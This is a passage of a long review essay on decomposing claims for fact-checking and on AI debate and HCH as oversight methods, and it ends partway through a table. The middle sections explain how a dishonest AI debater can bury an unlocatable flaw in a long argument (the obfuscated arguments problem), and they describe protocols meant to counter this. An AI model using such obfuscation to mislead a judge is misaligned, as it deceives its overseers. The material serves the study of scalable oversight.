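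PredPatt also changed which model looked most accurate. GPT-4's biographies scored highest with each of the other six methods, but came third with PredPatt, behind those of ChatGPT and the smaller Alpaca 65B. About 17% of the subclaims that PredPatt extracted from GPT-4's biographies did not follow from the text, compared with 6% for Alpaca 65B. GPT-4 therefore scored lower partly because PredPatt made more errors in splitting its biographies.

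### Equal averages can hide a difference

The prompts with the most and the fewest subclaims both gave an average score of 33.0, which might suggest that granularity doesn't matter. But the scores of individual models moved in opposite directions:

| Model that wrote the biographies | Score with about 20 subclaims | Score with about 44 subclaims |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 54.8 | 51.1 |
| ChatGPT | 51.4 | 48.2 |
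| Alpaca 13B | 35.1 | 38.9 |
| Dolly 12B | 13.9 | 16.5 |

The subclaim counts are averages across all 12 models. The finer split cut GPT-4's lead over Alpaca 13B from about 20 points to 12.

Some of these shifts could be noise. GPT-3.5 wrote the splits at a temperature of 0.7, and Wanner and colleagues don't report running any method twice. The closest thing to a rerun is a pair of FActScore prompts that differ only in the number of examples. For a given model's biographies, their scores differ by 0.5 points on average and by 1.6 at most. Scores from FActScore's prompt differ by an average of 2.3 points from those of the WiCE prompt, and by the same average from those of the prompt that produces very small pieces. This suggests a real but modest effect, about four times the difference between two nearly identical prompts.

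These figures are averages over 500 biographies, so changes in opposite directions will partly cancel out. The score of a single biography could depend much more on the split.

### Each checker has its own best size

In *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025) asked how large the pieces should be. They define the atomicity of a piece as

atomicity = log₂(number of facts in the piece)

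Atomicity is 0 for a piece with one fact, 1 for a piece with two, and 2 for a piece with four. High atomicity therefore means large pieces here, but small pieces for Wanner and colleagues.

The researchers started with single facts that people had extracted from texts written by ChatGPT and by Perplexity, an AI search engine. They merged these in pairs, then merged the pairs, and so on, to make claims of up to 16 facts. They also split single facts into smaller pieces. For example, they split "The String is a collection of poetry" into "String exists", "String is a collection" and "The collection is composed of poetry". The resulting claims had six levels of atomicity, from −1 for these pieces to 4 for claims of 16 facts.

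They then measured each checker's confidence, which is the absolute difference between the probabilities it gives to "true" and "false". Confidence peaked at different sizes:

| Checker | Facts per piece at peak confidence |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B with retrieved passages | 1 |
| Instruction-trained LLaMA 7B with retrieved passages | 2 |
| T5 3B, trained on FActScore data, with retrieved passages | 4 |
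| Llama 3 8B without any sources | 4 |

The best piece size probably differs between checkers, partly because large and small pieces cause different mistakes. When a piece contains several facts, a checker may accept all of them because it finds evidence for some. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found this mistake repeatedly in an analysis of errors. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes the same problem, in which strong evidence for two parts of a claim can outweigh evidence against the third.

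Small pieces avoid this problem, but they can lose their context or become too trivial to be worth checking. A checker that overlooks details may need them, but they add little if it already handles long claims well. The best size can also depend on whether the checker has evidence to consult. Llama 3 8B did best on single-fact claims when it was given passages and on four-fact claims when it wasn't. Perhaps a single fact is easier to match to a passage, while a longer claim gives a model without sources more clues about who or what it is about.

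Confidence is an imperfect substitute for accuracy, though. The two had a correlation of 0.88 across the checkers, sources and sizes, but they sometimes differed widely. When Llama 3 8B had a few worked examples instead of sources, its confidence on single facts from Perplexity averaged about 0.7, while its accuracy was between 17% and 31%, depending on the split.

### The model that writes the split

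Lu and colleagues also trained a small network to choose the size of the pieces for a given checker. At each step, the network decides whether to split a claim in two or leave it whole. It receives a reward if the checker is more confident about the two halves than about the original claim, and a penalty if the checker is less confident.

They compared this learned policy with four prompts, using the weakest-link rule throughout. The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3 8B with retrieved passages on single facts from Perplexity, by the model that wrote the splits.

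| Method | Splits by Llama 3 70B | Splits by DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore's prompt | 56% | 84% |
| Prompt for pieces smaller than one fact | 76% | 77% |
| WiCE prompt | 76% | 86% |
| Prompt by Wanner and colleagues | 24% | 80% |
| Learned policy | 80% | 82% |

With Llama 3 70B as the decomposer, accuracy ranges from 24% to 80% across methods for the same claims and the same checker, so at least 56% of the verdicts must differ between the worst and best methods. Both models ran at temperature 0, but even if a lot of noise remained, the split effect would be at least 0.56², or about 31 percentage points, by the same reasoning as for the small decomposers in the previous section.

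With DeepSeek-V3, the range shrinks to 9 points. The prompt by Wanner and colleagues goes from by far the worst method to close to the average, with the same wording and examples. Most of the effect in the first column therefore seems to come from how Llama 3 70B carried out the instructions rather than from the granularity the prompts asked for.

This was also an unusually hard test, because each claim contained only one fact, which left little to split. But with DeepSeek-V3 and the same checker, accuracy still varied across methods on longer claims, by 11 points for claims with two facts and by 7 points for claims with four.

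### A gain on one set of claims and a loss on another

Lu and colleagues report that the learned policy raised accuracy by an average of 0.12, on a scale from 0 to 1, for claims from Perplexity with two or four facts. They describe the improvement for claims from ChatGPT as negligible, but by their own figures, the policy's accuracy on those claims was about 0.11 lower than that of the four prompts, averaged over the three versions of the checker and both sizes.

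They attribute the difference to the claims themselves, since ChatGPT's were more complex and harder for a small checker to verify. The weakest-link rule may also have contributed. With the checker that received worked examples, all four prompts had the same accuracy, 83.5%, on ChatGPT's four-fact claims, and three of the four had the same accuracy, 39.2%, on Perplexity's.

Four quite different splits are unlikely to get the same score by chance. The simplest explanation is that the checker rejected at least one piece of every claim, so the system rejected every claim. Its accuracy would then equal the share of claims that were false, which would be 83.5% for ChatGPT and 39.2% for Perplexity.

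If so, the learned policy could only change the result by accepting some claims. That would help with Perplexity, where most claims would be true, and hurt with ChatGPT, where most would be false. The policy did help with Perplexity and hurt with ChatGPT, so part of the 0.12 gain may come from accepting more claims rather than from better telling true claims from false ones.

### Why studies disagree about splitting

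Most other studies only compare one split with no split, but they still show which conditions make verdicts change.

In *Decomposition Dilemmas*, Hu, Long and Wang (2024) sought to explain why splitting claims improved fact-checking in some studies and worsened it in others. According to Lu and colleagues' summary of the results, splitting helps weak checkers more than strong ones because it gives them simpler claims to check.

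The results in *MiniCheck* (2024) fit this pattern. The paper split claims into two to four facts each and applied the weakest-link rule. GPT-4's performance hardly changed, while smaller specialised checkers sometimes did better and sometimes worse.

In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) studied which evidence should go with each subclaim. They split 399 rumours that spread on Twitter during breaking news into 1,169 subclaims. Human annotators labelled each subclaim true, false or unverified and marked the evidence for it.

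The model Qwen3-14B then judged the rumours known to be true or false. The table gives its F1, a score from 0 to 1 that reflects both missed cases and false alarms.

| What the model received | F1 |
|---|---|
| The whole claim with all its evidence | 0.564 |
| Subclaims with correct labels, and all the evidence repeated for each | 0.587 |
| Subclaims with correct labels, each with its own evidence | 0.627 |
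| Subclaims without labels, and all the evidence repeated for each | 0.581 |
| Subclaims without labels, each with its own evidence | 0.549 |

Splitting a claim into subclaims raised F1 by 0.06 when each subclaim had its own evidence, but the model also had the correct label for every subclaim, which a real fact-checker wouldn't have. Without the labels, splitting the claim and giving each subclaim its own evidence led to a lower score than not splitting it.

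The paper also reports a fall of 0.07 on another dataset, MMM-Fact, where subclaims had no labels and no evidence of their own. The difference between +0.06 and −0.07 therefore doesn't show the effect of evidence alone.

A fairer comparison uses labels that Qwen3-14B predicted itself, as a real system would have to. With these labels and the same subclaims, F1 was about 0.60 when each subclaim had its own evidence and 0.43 when the model saw all the evidence each time.

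### Two results on one set of numerical claims

*QuanTemp* (2024) introduces a large collection of real claims that involve numbers or dates, and reports that splitting them improved F1 by 31.6%. It also gives one example of an error from splitting a claim too finely and one from not splitting a claim enough.

A year later, Chungkham, V and colleagues (2025), in *Think Right, Not More*, found that splitting slightly reduced performance on the same collection. They had Llama 3.1 8B check each claim ten times, then chose a verdict either by majority vote or with a second model trained to pick the best line of reasoning. These are the F1 scores, on a scale from 0 to 100:

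| Claims | Majority vote, whole | Majority vote, split | Trained model, whole | Trained model, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 34.9 | 37.5 | 44.2 | 43.8 |
| False | 68.6 | 69.3 | 75.3 | 76.3 |
| Conflicting | 35.1 | 32.3 | 40.3 | 35.2 |
| Average | 46.2 | 46.4 | 53.2 | 51.8 |

The average barely changed with majority voting and fell by 1.5 points with the trained model. Performance dropped most clearly on "conflicting" claims, which are partly right and partly wrong.

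Chungkham and colleagues found that some subquestions were about side issues and led the model away from the claim's main point. They also suggest that ten attempts already cover different aspects of a claim, so splitting adds little. That and the different checking models could both help explain why their result differs from the earlier one.

### What makes the effect large or small?

The quality of the decomposer seems to matter most. The largest effects come from PredPatt's strange sentences and from the poor results with Llama 3 70B. Those poor Llama results mostly disappeared when DeepSeek-V3 wrote the splits.

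Recent decomposers make few obvious mistakes. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 subclaims by hand and found one that misrepresented the original text and another 13 that were hard to understand without their context.

A good model can still split a claim badly if the method forces it to. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) describes a fixed template that splits every claim into who, what, when, where, why and how. A short claim may not contain all six, so the template produces vague fragments. Letting the number of pieces depend on the claim avoids this.

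The effect of a bad split also depends on the recomposition rule. Suppose a text contains 40 true subclaims and the decomposer mistakenly adds a false one. The FActScore falls only from 100% to 98%, but the weakest-link verdict changes from true to false. This may partly explain why most of the methods that Wanner and colleagues compared gave similar scores, while accuracy varied so much in Lu and colleagues' study.

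*VETSCORE* (Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues, 2026) reports the smallest effect. It presents a system that checks AI-written answers to vets' questions against quotations from the cited research. The system's score is a weighted percentage. Each subclaim gets a rating from 1 to 5 for how much harm it could do if wrong, and its weight is that rating raised to the power of 2.426. A wrong dose, rated 5, therefore counts about 50 times as much as a minor detail rated 1.

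Weighting the subclaims makes the score less sensitive to trivial ones. Suppose an answer contains one unsupported dose and one supported detail. If the decomposer split the detail into four, the ordinary percentage of supported subclaims would rise from 50% to 80%, but the weighted score would rise only from 2% to 7%.

The researchers examined the splits of 120 passages and found problems in 11. Five subtly changed the meaning, three did not split the passage enough, two contained references that were unclear without context, and one had uninformative subclaims. They corrected these 11 splits by hand and ran the checker on the new subclaims. On a scale from 0 to 1, the scores of those passages changed by an average of 0.07, though some of that may be noise from rerunning the checker. Averaged over all 120 passages, the change was 0.006.

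That average is so small mainly because 109 of the passages kept their original splits. Even among the 11 corrected passages, only three scores changed by more than 0.1. The experiment measured only the effect of correcting mistakes, and replacing one good split with another might also have changed some scores.

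## Can whoever chooses the split decide the answer?

In most of the fact-checking and question-answering studies, the people and models who chose the splits had nothing to gain from a particular answer. Ought's game included a dishonest expert, but the judges chose the questions. If the person arguing for an answer also chooses the split, the result depends on whether anyone else can find the flaws in the split.

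### A good split may exist without anyone finding it

Suppose someone has to show that there are infinitely many prime numbers. Anyone who knows the standard proof will ask whether you can always find a prime that isn't on a given finite list. You can, by multiplying the primes on the list and adding 1. Dividing the resulting number by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1, so none of that number's prime factors are on the list. Each step is easy to check, but someone who doesn't know the proof may never think to ask that question.

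This difference matters when comparing HCH, the endless tree of copies of one person, with AI debate. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two AI systems argue about a question and a human judges which gave the most true and useful information. In recursive versions, a debater splits a claim into subclaims, and the debate continues with one of these until it reaches something the judge can check directly.

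The two methods rely on different hypotheses:

- *Debate.* For every question, there is a tree for the correct answer in which the judge can confidently check everything at the bottom.
- *HCH.* For every question, the tree that the copies actually build returns the correct answer.

A debater who already knows the answer can present the best tree for it, but the human in HCH has to choose subquestions without knowing the answer or where the subquestions will lead. HCH therefore requires the human to find a good tree, which is a stronger requirement than that one exists.

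Suppose a question has 10,000 possible splits, and only one leads to subquestions that the nodes can answer. A human with time to try 100 of them at random will find the right one 1% of the time. In HCH, the human could cover all 10,000 by giving 100 different splits to each of 100 copies, and a large enough tree might make considerable progress by brute force. The human could also ask a copy how best to split the question. But finding a good split may be as hard as answering the question, because people often discover good subquestions only after working on bad ones.

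The hypothesis for debate has a gap too, because it only guarantees a good tree for the correct answer. A dishonest debater will present a different tree, and the opponent then has to find the flaw in it. An opponent with unlimited computing power could always do this, but real debaters may not be able to.

### A flaw that neither debater can locate

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) tested debate with human debaters and judges. They found what is called the *obfuscated arguments problem*: a dishonest debater could often make an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Both debaters knew the conclusion was wrong, but neither knew which step contained the error.

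Suppose a dishonest debater splits a false claim into 100 plausible steps that must all be true for the claim to hold, and exactly one is false. The honest debater can say only that each step has a 1% chance of being the false one. The judge checks some steps at random. The last column of the table assumes that, before checking, the judge thought it equally likely that all the steps were true or that exactly one was false.

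| Steps checked | Chance of finding the false step | Judge's confidence in the argument if no check finds a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 50.3% |
| 10 | 10% | 52.6% |
| 50 | 50% | 66.7% |
| 95 | 95% | 95.2% |

The judge learns almost nothing from ten successful checks. If the debater also splits every step into 100 smaller ones, and only one part of the false step is false, checking a single smaller step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding the error.

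A judge who accepts every argument in which nobody has found a flaw will accept this false claim 90% of the time after ten checks. If the debater had to split the claim into two steps, and the honest debater could easily refute the false step, the same judge would reject the claim every time, so the split alone can change the verdict.

### Is 8,051 a prime number?

Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048, a 617-digit number, to illustrate the problem, but a smaller number shows how it works. A number that isn't prime must have a factor between 2 and its square root, which for 8,051 is just under 90. A dishonest debater can therefore split the claim "8,051 is prime" into nine subclaims: it has no factor from 2 to 9, none from 10 to 19, and so on up to 89. The first eight are true, but the last is false because 83 × 97 = 8,051.

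An honest debater can show that 8,051 isn't prime without looking for a factor. If it were prime, dividing 2⁸⁰⁵⁰ by it would leave a remainder of 1, but the remainder is 2,274. This argument has two steps, the calculation and the theorem that the remainder must be 1 for every odd prime.

A judge could check all nine ranges for 8,051. But if a number is the product of two secret primes with hundreds of digits each, nobody knows an efficient way to find them, although similar tests still quickly show that the number isn't prime. Both debaters then know that one of the ranges contains a factor, but neither can point to it. The dishonest debater can also make the same complaint about the honest argument, that one of its steps must be wrong but it's hard to tell which.

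Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would defeat debate in practice. The two arguments look very different, and the honest debater might convince the judge that a mistake in the primality test would be much easier to find than a factor. They were more worried about physics questions, including one about icebergs and one about a ball on a string, where they could see no reliable difference between obfuscated and honest arguments.

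### Why not reject every long argument?

Honest arguments can also be long, and a single error can ruin them. Barnes and Christiano drew trees for two honest physics arguments, and each had 20 to 30 nodes even with large parts missing. At the bottom of a tree, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, a requirement they thought was probably unreasonable.

Even that confidence may not be enough, because small doubts build up over many steps, as errors do under the weakest-link rule. A judge who is 99% sure of each of 100 independent steps can be only 37% sure that all of them are true, and so may reject the argument even if they are. A limit of 20 steps would rule out the dishonest argument with 100 steps, but it would also exclude every true claim that can't be argued in 20 steps.

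This could exclude a lot of expert knowledge. Barnes and Christiano argue that experts can be justifiably confident of many things they couldn't prove to a layperson in small steps within a reasonable time. An expert may rely on concepts learned from years of examples, and an argument that doesn't use those concepts can be much longer than the expert's own reasoning.

Another option is to require the AI to write out the whole argument in steps that a human could judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this often won't work because the argument can be far too long for an AI to write out, even if the AI's own computation is short. The debate then has to follow one path through a tree of steps that nobody has seen in full.

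### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, gave the second debater an easier job. Bob, the *estimator*, doesn't have to find the false step. He only has to give sensible probabilities for the subclaims of Alice, the *prover*. A debate works like this:

1. Alice says whether the original claim is true, and Bob gives a probability that it is. The more probable Bob thinks Alice's answer is, the larger her small initial reward is on average.
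2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim, depending on the answers to the earlier ones.
4. The protocol calculates the probability of the claim that these estimates imply. If it differs from Bob's earlier figure in the direction Alice predicted, she gains the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses it.
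5. Alice picks a subclaim, and the debate repeats from step 2 with that subclaim.
6. In the last round, a human judgment takes the place of Bob's new estimates.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains, and the stakes grow by a fixed factor each round. Suppose Bob first gives a claim a probability of 0.9, but his estimates for the subclaims imply 0.6. Before the stakes are applied, Alice gains 0.3 if she said "too high" and loses 0.3 if she said "too low".

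Bob can now defend himself against the dishonest argument with 100 steps. He believes that exactly one step is false but has no idea which, so he gives each a 99% chance of being true. His estimates also depend on the earlier answers. The first step has a probability of 99/100, the second has 98/99 if the first is true, and so on, until the last has a probability of 0 if all the others are true. These numbers multiply to 0, which matches his view that the whole claim is false. (Treating the steps as independent would have implied 37%, and Alice could have profited from the inconsistency.)

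If Alice picks a step at random and says that 99% is too low, she gains 0.01 in 99% of cases and loses 0.99 in the other 1%, so her average gain is zero. Because she can't find the flaw either, she can't point to an estimate that is wrong in a predictable direction.

### Stability

Now suppose that Alice is honest and knows that all 100 steps are true. A dishonest Bob can give the same estimates as before, a probability of 0 for the whole claim and 99% for each step, and these are consistent with one another. Bob is completely wrong about the claim, but Alice gains only 0.01 whichever step she picks.

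To prevent this, the protocol needs honest arguments to be *stable*, which means that small errors in the subclaims' probabilities can't greatly change the probability of the claim. If the probability of each subclaim is off by at most ε, the condition is

change in the claim's probability ≤ ρ × ε

A smaller ρ means a more stable split. If Bob completely rejects a true claim and remains consistent, his probability for at least one subclaim must be wrong by at least 1/ρ. Alice can then pick that subclaim.

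| What the claim depends on | ρ | Smallest error that lets Bob reject it completely |
|---|---|---|
| All of 100 steps | 100 | 1% |
| A majority of 99 papers, 50 of which support it | 50 | 2% |
| A majority of 99 papers, 66 of which support it | 3.9 | 26% |
| A majority of three pieces of evidence, all of which support it | 1.5 | 67% |

The value for three pieces of evidence allows for Bob's doubts being linked. If he gives each piece an independent 10% chance of failing, the chance that the majority fails is 2.8%. But if he gives a 5% chance to each of the three ways in which exactly two pieces fail together, each piece still has a 10% chance of failing, and the chance that the majority fails rises to 15%.

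The 2025 version required ρ to be below 1. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a shorter account of the protocol, gave an example in which 90% confidence in each subclaim should lead to something like 95% confidence in the claim. No split can guarantee this if doubts can be linked, because Bob can put his entire 10% doubt on one combination of failures that overturns the claim, leaving at most 90% confidence in it. The corrected condition allows a ρ above 1, but with d rounds, training needs roughly ρᵈ debates to get a useful signal, so a large ρ requires many more debates.

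Splitting a fragile argument in stages doesn't avoid this problem. Alice could halve the 100 steps, then keep halving the parts until she reaches single steps. Each split then has a ρ of 2, but she needs seven rounds, and the factors multiply to 2⁷, or 128. Checking all 100 steps would take less work.

### What the proof guarantees

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice can guarantee herself a minimum reward, whatever Bob does, if she has a stable split at every level and knows the answer to every subclaim. They also prove that, whatever strategy Alice uses, including a dishonest one, some Bob with somewhat more computing power can keep her average reward roughly in proportion to how often her answers are correct. This limit holds even if her splits are unstable.

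On average, then, Alice can't gain from a false answer by choosing a clever split. But the split can still prevent a true answer from winning. Alice may know that a claim is true but have only a fragile argument for it, and the guarantee for honest provers doesn't cover that case.

The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but it constructs him using a procedure that requires the correct answers, so nobody could use that procedure to train him. The bound on his size also more than quadruples with each additional subclaim, so Alice can present only a few at a time.

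Bob also has to know what Alice knows. In the comments on his post with Brown-Cohen, Irving wrote that if Alice is a much stronger model, she may find arguments Bob can't defend against. Another commenter asked about systematic bias in human judges, and Irving agreed that it could break the method.

The biggest open question is whether most true claims have stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show how to make one by majority vote if there is enough independent evidence. The protocol doesn't check independence, so safety in these cases depends on the evidence being independent. Three news articles based on the same press release, for example, could look like three separate pieces of evidence and all repeat the same error.

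Barnes praised the mathematics in the same discussion, but didn't think the protocol solved the examples in her original post. She had always seen the problem as telling honest arguments apart from obfuscated ones, since it is easy to avoid being fooled by ignoring every suspicious argument. The 2025 condition excluded any argument in which every step must be correct. She thought obfuscation might be rare in practice, or that the honest debaters in her experiments might have been able to make more use of independent evidence. A better protocol might also detect when debaters understand an argument well enough to know where to look for a flaw.

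### Letting Bob reject the split

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice splits the claim and answers every subclaim. Bob then calculates ρ, which equals *fractional block sensitivity*, a quantity computer scientists already used for other purposes. If ρ is above an agreed limit, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random and the debate continues with it. A human judges the last subclaim.

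Bob doesn't need to know which subclaims are false. He gives each one a weight, so that any set of subclaims whose errors would overturn the claim has weights adding up to at least 1. Within that constraint, he makes the total weight of all the subclaims, ρ, as small as possible. He then picks each subclaim with a probability equal to its weight divided by ρ.

Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support a claim that needs a majority. If the claim is false, at most 49 really support it, so at least 17 of the 66 must be wrong. Bob gives each of the 66 a weight of 1/17, for a total of 3.9, and has at least a 26% chance of picking a wrong one. If Alice had said that only 50 papers support the claim, one error would be enough to overturn the majority, and Bob would have only a 2% chance of finding it. The protocol therefore lets him reject that split.

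With d rounds and a limit of ρ, a false answer has at least a 1/ρᵈ chance of losing. For a limit of 4 and three rounds, this is 1 in 64, so about 190 debates are enough to catch a false answer with 95% probability. By comparison, a full tree with three levels and 99 subclaims per split has 970,299 questions at the bottom. An honest Alice whose splits stay under the limit never loses, so a single loss shows that she made a mistake.

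This guarantee is stronger than the one for prover-estimator debate because it holds for each individual question instead of on average, and Bob can follow the same procedure whatever Alice does. But an honest Alice still needs to find a split under the limit for every claim along the way, so if she has only a fragile argument, she loses even when she is right.

Li and colleagues also prove that a method can't avoid needing this many judgments if individual judgments are its only source of information about human judgment. If every split in a tree has a sensitivity of at least ρ and the questions at the bottom are all different, any reliable method of checking that tree needs on the order of ρᵈ judgments. Even an honest opponent who can see the whole tree can't reduce this number. To need fewer judgments, a method would have to use some additional structure in them, or Alice would have to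 find a more stable tree.

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) replaces the two debaters with a single AI, which proves that it correctly carried out a computation that relies on human judgments. According to Li and colleagues, this works if the result can tolerate a small fraction of wrong judgments, or if the judgments have a special algebraic structure. The computation must be fixed at the start, which prevents the AI from manipulating the answer by choosing new splits during the exchange, but someone still has to choose the computation.

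### A first test with language models

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play prover-estimator debate. Alice and Bob started as the same Llama model with 1 billion parameters. The questions came from QuALITY, a reading test with passages of several thousand words, and larger commercial models stood in for the human judge. Guan and Hou trained Bob to give accurate probabilities, and rewarded Alice for finding subclaims where those probabilities were wrong and for splits that led to correct answers.

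The training largely failed. Bob's accuracy stayed around 60% with no clear upward trend, and Alice's average reward was mostly negative. The 3-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions had similar problems. In one sample debate with the 3-billion-parameter model, Alice's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and Bob gave probabilities near 50% even though he could read the passage.

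Guan and Hou attribute this to a basic mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what models learn in training, and argue that insufficient scale isn't the only cause. Their experiments can't really settle this, because even the largest model was small by 2026 standards and the debates had few rounds. Their abstract describes strategies that exploit Bob's weaknesses, but in their measurements for the 1-billion-parameter model, Alice hardly changed during training.

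The study also didn't test obfuscation, because it had no arguments with deliberately hidden flaws. Irving had made a similar complaint in 2025, writing that experiments since the original post had been too weak to detect the problem. He and his colleagues hoped to build datasets for detecting it and to run more debates with people.

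## How can a tree's answer be made less dependent on the split?

Debate protocols limit the harm from a bad split by letting an opponent attack it. A tree without an opponent needs another safeguard, and the simplest is to split the question in several ways and combine the answers.

### Voting over several splits

One way is to have a decomposer write several splits, have nodes run each one to the end, and take the most common final answer. Ought considered ensembling as a way to correct careless mistakes, but in ensembling every voter works within the same split. Voting on each subquestion can even widen the gap between two splits, as the contract case showed.

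Suppose on 10% of a set of yes-or-no questions, every split leads to the wrong answer because all the nodes share a false belief. On the other 90%, each split independently leads to the right answer 80% of the time. The last column shows how often a second vote over new splits would give a different answer.

| Splits per vote | Right answers | Two votes disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 29% |
| 3 | 81% | 17% |
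| 5 | 85% | 10% |
| 25 | 90% | under 0.1% |

With 25 splits, it hardly matters which ones the decomposer happened to write, but one answer in ten is still wrong.

Errors can also be partly shared. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) considers N voters who are each right with probability p, where ρ is the average correlation between one voter being right and another being right. The variance of the share of correct votes is

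p(1 − p)/N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

This never falls below p(1 − p)ρ, however many voters there are, so N correlated voters are worth only N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. If ρ is 0.2, ten voters are worth 3.6 and a hundred are worth 4.8.

Models that vote on the same question seem to be about this correlated, or more. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten model judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, and differences in model family or prompt style did not remove the shared errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models from seven families were equivalent to 2.0 to 2.5 independent ones. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although for 98.4% of questions at least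 one model was right.

Different splits may share fewer errors than this, because a false belief about one fact affects only the splits that rely on it. Two studies have tried taking a vote across different splits. Pan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-Checking Complex Claims with Program-Guided Reasoning*, had a model turn each claim into a short program. For the claim that James Cameron and the director of *Interstellar* were both born in Canada, the program checks Cameron's birthplace, finds the film's director, checks that person's birthplace, and combines the results. A majority vote over five programs scored higher than a single program in seven of eight tests and lower in the other, where the score fell from 59.2 to 57.7. The average gain across all eight was about 1 point out of 100.

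Kim, Park and Han (2026), in *Hi-Q*, voted across up to three splits of each of 1,000 questions that require several facts. The answer exactly matched the expected one 37.4% of the time with one split, 38.3% with two and 39.0% with three. Two splits cost 1.8 times as much as one, and three cost 2.6 times as much. Any disagreement between two splits is a tie, which a judge had to break, so the gain from one split to two came from the judge. Kim and colleagues think the gains are small because a bad split usually finds no answer, which leads their system to split further instead of passing a wrong answer upward.

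Neither study compared its vote with a vote over the same number of runs of one split, so it isn't clear how much the variety of splits contributed. A vote over sampled splits also adds worse splits to a better one. *Answering Questions by Meta-Reasoning over Multiple Chains of Thought* (2023) found that a model's most likely chain of subquestions was more accurate than chains sampled at random.

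If most splits lead to the same wrong answer, that answer will win the vote. *DIANOIA* (2026) reports a similar failure in a mathematics competition, where voting over one model's repeated attempts lowered accuracy from 70.0% to 56.7%. The drop amounts to only four of the competition's 30 problems.

The result also depends on how the decomposer samples splits. Suppose one decomposer writes seven splits that divide the frog's volume by the volume of a cell, and three that count cells by body part. The vote gives 10 million cells. If another decomposer writes three of the first kind and seven of the second, the vote gives about 20 million. Averaging instead of voting narrows the gap, giving about 13 and 17 million.

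In *GlobalRAG* (2025), just over 56% of a model's correct answers came from distinct plans, and the rest repeated a plan already used for the same question. Repeats give extra votes to the split the model produces most often. Someone could remove the duplicates, but would first have to decide when two splits count as the same.

### Checking and repairing the split

Voting gives bad splits the same weight as good ones. A decomposer can instead check a split for faults before work starts on any node.

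*CREDENCE* describes a system that does this for fact-checking. After a model splits a sentence into subclaims, a program makes three checks:

- Each subclaim makes only one statement, judging by its grammar.
- Every name, date and number in the sentence appears in at least one subclaim.
- No two subclaims are nearly identical.

If a check fails, fixed rules divide the subclaim, restore what is missing or delete the duplicate. If that isn't enough, the model tries once to repair it. For example, if a sentence about Einstein's work and his Nobel Prize produced a subclaim beginning with "He", the repair would replace "He" with Einstein's name so that a node could check the subclaim alone.

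With the model Qwen3-8B, the share of splits that passed all three checks rose from 45% to 88% on 100 test sentences. But the researchers built those sentences using the same logic as the repair rules. On 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, the share rose only from 83% to 88%.

These checks don't test whether a subclaim keeps the original sentence's meaning. If the sentence is "The minister denied taking £500" and the decomposer writes "The minister took £500", the subclaim passes all three. The researchers measured faithfulness to the original separately, but a low score didn't trigger a repair. The model's repairs also introduced new faults in about 4% of cases, for example by merging two statements about a vaccine trial into one.

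With the same checking model, the system's splits led to more accurate verdicts than FActScore's on all five datasets tested, by 1 to 22 percentage points. The split therefore mattered, but it is unclear whether the repairs helped, because the system's splits were not compared with the unrepaired ones.

The paper also gives two conflicting recomposition rules. It first says that the verdict on a claim is the majority verdict on its subclaims, and later that one refuted subclaim refutes the whole claim. A claim with two supported parts and one refuted part would pass under the first rule and fail under the second. The paper's worked example fits the second rule.

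The choice matters for its largest gain, from 54% to 80% on scientific claims. By the paper's count, 124 of the 188 claims were false, so rejecting every claim would have been right 66% of the time. If one refuted part was enough to reject a claim, some of the gain may have come from rejecting more claims.

*Hi-Q* checks coverage more directly. Whenever the system splits a question in two, a model judges whether answering both parts would answer the original. If not, the system makes one attempt at a repair, and if that fails, it stops splitting that question. The check raised the score for word overlap with the correct answer from 56.5 to 57.2 overall, and from 38.2 to 39.2 on questions that needed four facts.

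The overall gain is small partly because the system repaired splits for only about 7% of the questions. If the whole gain came from those questions, their scores rose by about 10 points on average.

But two splits can pass every check and still give different answers. Both splits of the frog question, for example, have full coverage and a valid rule. A stricter check could also reject splits in which a small error overturns the answer, as the debate protocol by Li and colleagues does. Some questions would then get no answer even though someone had found a correct split.

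### Training the decomposer on results

Researchers can reward a decomposer when its splits lead to correct verdicts, instead of specifying what a good split looks like. Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues did this in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*. They first trained Llama 3.1 8B to imitate the splits of a much larger model. They then had the trained model write several splits of each sentence and rewarded it for correct formatting, for how well a fixed checker's verdict matched the truth, and for how well each subclaim met a list of quality criteria.

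This raised the average F1 across six tests from 69.2 to 71.8 out of 100. The table shows two of the tests, one on biographies like those in the training data and the other on answers to general knowledge questions from the FELM dataset. The two middle rows omit both the imitation stage and the quality criteria.

| Training | F1, biographies | Subclaims | F1, FELM | Subclaims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
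| None | 67.5 | 2.00 | 68.6 | 5.05 |
| Reward for a correct verdict | 70.9 | 1.95 | 58.9 | 3.78 |
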